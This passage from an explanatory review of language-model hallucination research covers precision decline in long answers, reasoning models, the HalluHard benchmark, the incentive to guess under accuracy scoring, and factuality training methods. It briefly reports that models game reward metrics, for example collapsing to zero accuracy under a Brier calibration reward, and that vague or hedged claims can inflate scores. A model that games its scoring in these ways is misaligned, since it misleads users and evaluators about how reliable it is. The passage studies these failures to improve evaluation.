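In a second, more direct test, they changed facts in the first sentence of a biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The changes lowered the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the second sentence's precision fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Precision in all the text after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%, perhaps because the model also left out some details. The average number of claims in that text fell from 60.4 to 58.6.

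This is good evidence that small factual errors cause few errors later in an answer. But hardly anything else in a biography depends on the person's birthday, so a wrong profession might cause more.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length itself by asking for biographies in two parts and checking only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. When it covered early life, the precision of the career section was 92.50% after the shortest text and 92.26% after about 400 words. When it covered personal life, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. A few hundred words of earlier text therefore made no real difference. The experiment didn't test what happens after many thousands of words.

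The last experiment tested whether the model was running out of facts. It kept each answer at about 400 words but changed how many topics the answer covered. In one version, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two answers that each gave 200 words to each topic, in opposite orders. Both versions had the same total number of words on each topic, but only the first required the model to find enough material about someone's early life to fill 400 words.

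For every pair of topics, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when an answer covered both topics than when it covered one. It rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. All these figures are below the 90.5% for an ordinary 500-word biography, where the model could choose what to write about. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the decline is "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and fills the remaining space with less certain details.

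One of their examples doesn't fit this explanation very well. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly says he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The 100-word version says he held the post from February 2010, so the model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment.

The study also tested only GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues had to rely on its answers alone to infer which facts it had stored. A different experiment suggests that running out of facts is not the whole explanation. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares models' accuracy on questions asked one at a time with their accuracy when one long question asks for the same facts. Most models got 30% to 50% right in either format, but almost all did better with separate questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell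 steadily from the first fact requested to the last. An answer was also more likely to be correct when it followed correct answers than when it followed errors.

Both formats asked for the same facts, so a shortage of facts can't explain the difference between them. The two results are compatible because GPT-4o could choose what to put in a biography, whereas here the question determined the content. A model that can choose can start with the facts it is most likely to get right. When a user asks for a fixed list, handling several requests at once also seems to lower accuracy.

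Models that describe pictures show a similar position effect. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested three of them on 500 photographs and found that they mentioned nonexistent objects more often towards the end of a description. Experiments that changed the picture or the accompanying text suggested that context, and not just length, may be an underlying cause.

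### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them mainly on math and programming problems. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The first in each pair is a reasoning model, and the second is an ordinary model from the same developer. All four date from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives the precision of the final answers and then the average number of supported claims. The Biography set contains Min and colleagues' 183 names, and the two "Hard" sets contain especially difficult prompts.

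| Test set | Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 73.6%, 33.8 | 56.7%, 42.8 | 75.0%, 43.1 | 65.3%, 42.1 |
| FAVA | 57.8%, 25.2 | 44.3%, 34.0 | 63.0%, 36.6 | 50.8%, 32.2 |
| AlpacaFact | 65.7%, 27.4 | 53.1%, 36.3 | 66.9%, 35.2 | 55.5%, 30.0 |
| Biography | 26.5%, 10.1 | 15.5%, 10.7 | 39.8%, 24.0 | 31.8%, 19.0 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.6%, 8.9 | 13.9%, 8.8 | 22.3%, 10.9 | 14.8%, 8.0 |
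| FactBench-Hard | 62.2%, 26.1 | 46.1%, 31.5 | 62.9%, 34.2 | 50.1%, 30.5 |
| **Average** | **51.4%, 21.9** | **38.3%, 27.3** | **55.0%, 30.7** | **44.7%, 27.0** |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on every test set, but QwQ gave more correct information, with an average of 27.3 supported claims against Qwen's 21.9. Almost all of that gain came from LongFact, FAVA, AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard. On biographies, QwQ averaged only 10.7 supported claims against Qwen's 10.1, although dividing these figures by precision suggests that QwQ made about 69 claims per answer and Qwen about 38. These totals are rough because they come from averages, but they suggest that nearly all of the extra claims were unsupported. One would expect this if QwQ had few correct facts left to add about these people.

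Answer length is unlikely to explain why R1's precision was ten points lower than V3's. R1 also made fewer supported claims, but its answers were not necessarily shorter, since unsupported claims add length too. On biographies, the same rough calculation gives about 60 claims per answer for both models, of which 19 were supported for R1 and 24 for V3. Across all six sets, R1 appears to have made more claims in total, but by less than a tenth. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, even biographies five times as long lost only four points of precision.

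Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and programming neglects factuality, but this comparison doesn't test that. Their training later raised precision in a smaller reasoning model, so reasoning doesn't have to reduce precision.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, also preferred the less precise answers more often. It chose QwQ's answers over Qwen's 68% of the time and R1's over V3's 55% of the time. On Factory-Hard it chose QwQ's answers 76% of the time, although only about 14% of the claims in them were supported.

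### HalluHard

Newer models do much better on well-documented topics. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, so they built a harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

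An automatic judge then checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, reading the full text where possible. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers must not change over time. Checking only that the source exists would have missed this error.

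Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call. The programming column below is therefore a share of answers, while the legal, research and medical columns are shares of claims. The average combines both. The models date from late 2025.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Research | Medical |
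|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.8% | 67.8% | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% |
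| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% |

Most of the errors concerned what a source said, not whether it existed. On research questions without web search, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed the citation check and 83.9% failed the content check. Web search reduced these figures to 7.0% and 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that content errors are more common because paper titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with famous and obscure people.

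To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation-based subjects and checked at most five randomly chosen claims per answer. They argue this sampling makes the comparison fairer to models that write more. But a random sample only estimates an answer's precision, and precision still favours short, safe answers.

Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average rate by five points but made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek's. Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions. They report that stronger reasoning tends to produce longer, more detailed answers, which leave more room for error. Their figures support the first part of this better than the second:

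| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Both models cited more sources as they reasoned more, but GPT-5.2 had its lowest hallucination rate at the highest effort, and Claude's rate barely changed. An answer with more claims can contain more errors even when the share of errors stays the same or falls. The published claim totals can't show how much longer the answers became because they count at most five claims per answer.

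Hallucination rates also rose from one turn to the next in the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier mistakes remaining in the conversation, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. This is clearer evidence of errors carrying over than Zhao and colleagues found within single biographies, perhaps because a model can reuse a false reference more easily than a false birthday. But most of the incorrect references did not reappear, and rates may also have risen because follow-up questions asked for more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell in later turns, as requests narrowed from building something to tasks such as fixing a single function.

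Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to test when models make something up and when they decline to answer. Some questions were about invented artworks and research papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to decline when the work was invented, and had more trouble when it was real. Their explanation is that the training data contains no consistent information about an invented work, but often contains just enough about an obscure one for the model to attempt an answer.

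## Why do models guess, and what can they do instead in a long answer?

A model that has seen little about an obscure painting often invents the rest when it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which makes some false statements inevitable, and to the tests that developers use afterwards, which give no credit for admitting ignorance.

### Why pretraining produces errors

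Mistakes in the training text are an obvious cause, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if it had learned only from true statements. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. A model that accepts many false statements gives them a substantial probability, so it will also write them. A model that rejects many true statements has put its probability elsewhere, and most of the alternatives are false. The result is

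error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test statements misjudged) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total real frequency. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

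Models rarely misjudge spelling because it follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The full theorem also subtracts corrections from this minimum. By its formula, they come to about two percentage points for 100 million training examples and about twelve for one million, so the simple version is a good approximation only with a lot of training data.

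This result builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines "error" narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact there is whatever the source of the training documents contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This is close to what claim counters call unsupported.

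The proof applies to models straight after pretraining. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, because a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could in principle teach a language model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. On such a test, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday should guess, since a date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses real users' conversations and marks answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6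 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with invented facts.

These tests can affect a model that never trains on them, because developers choose training data and methods partly by the scores. Training on human preferences may also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who compare answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference.

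Results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned above, show this most clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the accuracy and error rates of two small reasoning models without web access, and Kalai and colleagues add how often each declined to answer. The last two rows give each model's score with one or three points subtracted for each wrong answer.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
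|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Correct − wrong | −4 | −51 |
| Correct − 3 × wrong | −56 | −201 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran the two models again. This time GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong. When they told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, it answered almost everything, with 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The instruction therefore added about 62 answers per hundred questions, of which about 6 were correct. About 43% of the model's answers were correct when it was free to decline, compared with roughly 9% of the added answers,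 so it was evidently fairly good at declining questions it couldn't answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target, *t*, for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the fixed penalty from the section on scoring rules, and under it, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than *t* confident.

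For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 80% confidence, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60% the average is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same average score. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A tester can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for an error.

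Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that developers should build it into the main benchmarks instead of a separate hallucination test. Stating the penalty lets the same model adjust how readily it guesses. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better.

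This was tested on four frontier models using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and declines to answer if they disagree. When the instructions forbid declining, it picks the better answer. Each cell shows the average SimpleQA score without the method, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
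|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .71 → .61 | .71 → .73 | .46 → .55 |
| GPT-5 | .49 → .42 | .50 → .51 | .18 → .30 |
| Grok 4 | .49 → .36 | .49 → .51 | .22 → .26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .37 → .34 | .46 → .47 | .14 → .17 |

The method lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones per hundred questions, which is worthwhile unless the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. When the models were told the scoring, the method helped all of them. But without it, all four models scored below zero when Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 and 9. They kept answering when they should have declined, so telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't ensure that it estimates its own confidence well.

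### Objections and replies

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's lack of knowledge and its incentive to answer, but never separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer differs. Fan and colleagues' results already suggest that incentives aren't the whole explanation. Ordinary tests reward guessing about both invented and obscure works, yet their models declined more often when the work was invented.

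The *Nature* experiment also shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a useful method, but it doesn't show that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always prevent a release. There is better evidence that rewards can change how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models.

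According to IBM Think, Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't very useful. Penalties don't fully solve this problem, because a program that always declines scores zero, which would have beaten all four frontier models at a penalty of 3. Soule also expects that models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues respond to the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable by saying that a model can abstain, but this doesn't resolve Soule's concern, because someone still has to decide how much abstention is acceptable.

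The errors begin in pretraining, but Vempala, a co-author, told IBM Think that rewarding "I don't know" at that stage might have side effects, because nobody fully understands why next-word prediction works as well as it does.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test with a stated confidence target differs from ordinary use. They also note that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could do far more harm than a wrong acronym.

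### A benchmark that subtracts wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, takes off one point for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

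Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable would rank first if wrong answers carried no penalty. If each wrong answer lost three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

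The benchmark calculates its "hallucination rate" differently from SimpleQA, dividing wrong answers by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. By that definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99% instead of 75%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would be 33% instead of 26%. This explains how Gemini 3 Pro could top the benchmark's first version with a rate of 88%, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports. It answered more questions correctly than its rivals, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

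A low rate doesn't guarantee a high score, either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current version, at 4%, but isn't among the top three overall, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

### What changes in a long answer

A model writing a biography has more options than answering or declining. If it's unsure where someone was born, it can leave out the birthplace, write "in the north of England", or write "probably in Leeds". A short-answer test rewards guessing because it gives no points for a missing answer, but factual precision ignores missing claims, so a model can score better by leaving out those it's unsure of.

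Kalai and colleagues' theory barely addresses this. It can treat a long answer as an error if the answer contains any falsehood, though they note that considering degrees of hallucination would be natural. Researchers have developed methods for each of the three choices.

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove doubtful claims from an answer until it meets a chosen error limit. Their method needs a small set of practice answers.

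1. Split each practice answer into claims, and have people mark each claim right or wrong.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by generating several more answers to the same prompt and counting how many of them agree with it.
3. For each practice answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes all of its wrong claims.
4. Sort these cut-offs from low to high. With 99 practice answers and a limit of 10% of answers containing an error, use the 90th.
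5. In a new answer, remove every claim that doesn't pass this cut-off, and join the others into a text.

The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new prompt is the same kind as the practice prompts, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the filter removes every error. This holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make the filter remove more true claims.

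In tests on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics, Mohri and Hashimoto reached guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output. The guarantee applies to the whole answer, so meeting it can mean removing many claims. In the earlier example of ten claims, if errors are independent, the first two claims have a 93% chance of both being right, and the first three have an 84% chance of all being right. A 90% guarantee for that answer alone would therefore keep only two of the ten claims.

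Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, raise two objections. The guarantee holds only on average over all prompts, so it can fail for some topics. For example, biographies of obscure people could be wrong much more often than biographies of celebrities. The filter can also remove many accurate and valuable claims. Their version adjusts the guarantee to the topic and lets the required level vary with the answer.

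**Making claims vaguer.** In theory, Mohri and Hashimoto's method also covers replacing a claim with a vaguer one, because a vaguer claim is compatible with more possible facts, but their experiments only remove claims. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, tried making answers vaguer on short questions. The model gives several answers, then combines them into one that is as specific as their agreement allows. If it gives three different days in 1961, the combined answer is "1961". When correct answers at any level of detail counted, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for rare subjects. Presumably, most of the specific answers that the method replaced were wrong only in their details.

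**Marking uncertainty.** In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to state its confidence in its text, for example by giving an estimated 30% chance that something is true. They call a text linguistically calibrated if readers can use it to make well-calibrated predictions.

The model first learns from example paragraphs that state how confident it should be in each claim, then trains with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, it writes a paragraph, and another model acts as a reader, using the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward rises with the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer.

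Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is 90% sure of one. With a logarithmic reward, a paragraph that conveys 90% confidence scores −0.33 on average, while one that omits the matter, leaving the reader at 50%, scores −0.69. If the model is only 60% sure, conveying 60% scores −0.67, barely better than omitting the matter, while making the reader 99% sure scores −1.85. The model therefore scores best by saying what it knows with the right degree of confidence, and bluffing lowers its score sharply. The model trained with this reward was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factuality, at similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to biographies, which had not been part of its training.

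Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, teach the same behaviour with examples instead of a simulated reader. They split a model's answers into claims, check each one, rewrite the wrong ones as expressions of uncertainty, and reassemble the answers. "She was born in 1952" might become "I am not sure when she was born". The model first learns to imitate these corrected answers, then trains on preference pairs, using DPO, to put the uncertainty in the right places. On three sets of long-answer prompts, this raised accuracy and reduced wrong claims while the answers stayed comprehensive. The rewritten claim about the birth date is more honest than the original, but it tells the reader less than "probably in the early 1950s" would.

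### How claim counters treat hedged and vague claims

FActScore labels each claim as supported or not, with no separate category for hedged claims such as "she was probably born in Leeds", so someone has to decide how to count them. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, six true and four false, and the model hedges three of the false ones and two of the true ones. Ignoring the hedges gives a precision of 60%. Leaving out the hedged claims gives 80%, because four of the five remaining claims are true. Counting every hedged claim as correct, on the grounds that it *might* be true, gives 90%.

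These three treatments also give a model different incentives. The first gives it no reason to hedge. The second treats a hedged claim as if it had been left out, so the model can add any number of doubtful claims without penalty if it marks them as doubtful. The third rewards hedging every claim, and an answer that did this would score 100% but be useless to the reader. OpenAI's grader for long answers can mark a claim "unsure" as well as true or false, but that label records the grader's uncertainty, not the answering model's.

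Scoring a model only on its stated confidence can reward false claims. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so a false claim with a stated confidence of 0% gets a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues warn that a model could hallucinate every time and have no calibration error if it always said it was wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports what looks like this outcome. Before training, the model had an accuracy of 9.3% and an average gap between confidence and correctness of .51. Training on the Brier score alone reduced the gap to .05 and accuracy to zero, and a logarithmic reward did much the same. Some of the other rewards tested roughly doubled accuracy and left a gap of about .15.

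Band and colleagues' reward makes it harder for a model to score well by filling a paragraph with false claims marked as unlikely. The reader has to answer questions that come from outside the paragraph, and those claims would give little help.

Vague claims are harder to score by counting than hedged ones, because a vague claim can be plainly true. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn". Suppose a model is 60% sure of the exact date and 95% sure of the season. The table shows each choice's expected score under a fixed penalty, first with both claims weighted equally. In the last column, a correct season earns only 0.235 points, because naming one of four seasons gives about 23.5% as much information, in bits, as naming one of 365 days.

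| Penalty for an error | Exact date | Season, full credit | Season, credit by information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

If all claims have equal weight, the vaguer claim has the higher expected score at every penalty, even if the model is 94% sure of the date. A model can therefore easily raise its score by being vague under any rule that counts claims equally. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because twenty vague claims meet a target of twenty as easily as twenty precise ones. Extracting only checkable claims would exclude "she had a varied career", but not "she was born in autumn", which is vague but checkable.

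Awarding credit by the amount of information in an answer changes the result. The model should then give the date if the penalty for an error is zero or one point, and the season if it is three. Yona and colleagues similarly score answers for informativeness as well as accuracy. However, the number of bits is only a rough guide to what a reader needs. Someone working out a person's age would find the year more useful than the day and month, even though the day and month may carry more bits.

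## What happens when models are trained on the share of correct claims?

Models trained on the share of correct claims usually make fewer errors, but their answers often get worse in some other way. Some models wrote less, while others added true statements that the user hadn't asked for, which also raise the share of correct claims.

### Preference pairs from checked answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used claim checking to create training data. They had Llama 1 7B, a small open model, write ten short biographies of each of 296 people. A checker scored each biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. They then paired every two biographies of the same person and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total. They trained two models on these pairs with DPO.

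A second version of the method did not need Wikipedia. A program turned each claim into a question, such as "Which instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers in the largest group of matching answers.

The table gives the average results for biographies of 59 other people.

| Model | Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
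|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | before DPO | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8% |
| | pairs scored with Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2% |
| | pairs scored by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| | pairs scored with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| | pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

With Wikipedia scoring, both models made more supported claims and far fewer unsupported ones, so the higher precision didn't come from saying less. With confidence scoring, both made fewer supported claims. Human checkers rated a sample of Llama 1's biographies 58% accurate before training and 85% afterwards. Automatic scoring gave 67% and 92%, an improvement of about the same size.

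GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained models less conversational than the originals in 78% of comparisons for Llama 1 and 66% for Llama 2. Some of the biographies also gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects a general assistant. They trained Llama 2 70B on two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the preferred answer followed the user's instructions better, as judged by the model itself. In the second, used only for questions that call for facts, the preferred answer had the larger share of correct claims. The win rate in the table compares each model with the one trained only on the first kind, using 805 general instructions. The other columns show results for biographies.

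| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Instruction pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Both, after factual fine-tuning (FLAME) | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

When the model was trained on factuality pairs instead of instruction pairs, each biography had about 11 fewer unsupported claims and 5 fewer supported ones. With a fixed penalty per error, this is an improvement if the penalty is more than about 0.43 points. But the judge preferred the factuality-trained model's answers only 41% of the time.

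The factuality-trained model's answers were 21% to 28% shorter than the instruction-trained model's on all four test sets. Compared with the model before preference training, they were about 5% shorter for biographies but more than 20% longer on the other three sets. Training on factuality pairs therefore mostly prevented the growth in length that ordinary preference training causes.

The last row of the table also includes an earlier step, fine-tuning on example answers, which developers usually do before preference training. For factual questions, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written examples with the model's own answers. They did this because of a pilot study in which they tried to improve Llama 2 7B with more accurate biographies, written by a version of the model that could look things up. Those biographies had a precision of 55%, against 39% for the model's own. Preference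 training that favoured them over the model's own lowered its precision to 23.5%, with about 35 unsupported claims per biography. Lin and colleagues conclude that such examples contain information that is new to the model, and that training on them teaches it to make unsupported claims.

FLAME's combined training seemed to avoid the trade-off, but an independent test didn't fully confirm this. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained the 70B models and got an even higher precision for biographies, 54.2%, but a win rate of 37.7% instead of 51.2%. Part of that gap may come from using different reward models and a different judge. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and the original judge was no longer available.

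### Why the more accurate answer is often the shorter one

Chen and colleagues at Meta explain why choosing accurate answers can teach a model to write shorter ones. If two drafts are identical except that one leaves out the false statements, that draft is both more accurate and shorter. Claims also become less reliable as an answer goes on, so choosing accurate answers favors drafts that stop early and leave out the model's least certain facts.

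Selecting drafts by precision also favours short ones by chance. Suppose every claim has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. Drafts with 5 claims and drafts with 20 have the same expected precision, but 33% of the short drafts contain no errors, compared with about 1% of the long ones. A developer who keeps the most precise of ten drafts will therefore often keep a short one. The least precise draft also tends to be short, so this effect partly cancels out in pairs that compare the best draft with the worst.

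In their first training stage, Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and prompted it with two hand-written examples to reason before answering. For each of 3,000 questions, they sampled ten answers and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest precision. Average precision on six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell on every set, from 23.5 to 17.5 on average. The hand-written examples may have contributed to the drop, since a model tends to imitate the length of the examples in its prompt. GPT-4o, the judge in these tests, still preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 51% of the time, so the lost detail didn't seem to hurt their ratings much.

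They then tried preference pairs chosen to prevent brevity. The two answers in a pair could differ in length by no more than about 10%, and their precision had to differ by more than ten points. Precision rose to 67.8% and the number of supported claims to 25.7, slightly more than the original model had made. But the win rate fell to 37.8%, so preventing brevity did not protect the quality of the answers.

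### The Meta reward

Preference training of this kind uses answers collected in advance. Chen and colleagues wanted to score the model's new answers as it learned, which required a faster checker. The VeriScore checker took about two minutes per answer. One pass through their 4,000 training questions, with four answers to each, would have taken about 22 days if the checker handled one answer at a time. They sent all of an answer's sentences to the checking model at once, did the same with the answer's claims, and ran the web searches in parallel. This cut the time to less than five seconds per answer but required 32 high-end graphics processors.

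For each question, the algorithm raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the average of the four and lowers the probability of the others. The reward, described in the section on scoring rules, is smoothed precision plus a detail term weighted by *w* and a relevance term weighted by *m*. The relevance term adds to the reward only if a judge prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote. During training, the judge was the original 8B model. For the final tests, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and the original, slower VeriScore as the checker, partly to show that the model hadn't merely adapted to the tools used in training.

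They trained the model with different weights on the three terms. The figures are averages over the six test sets.

| Terms in the reward | Detail weight (*w*) | Relevance weight (*m*) | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
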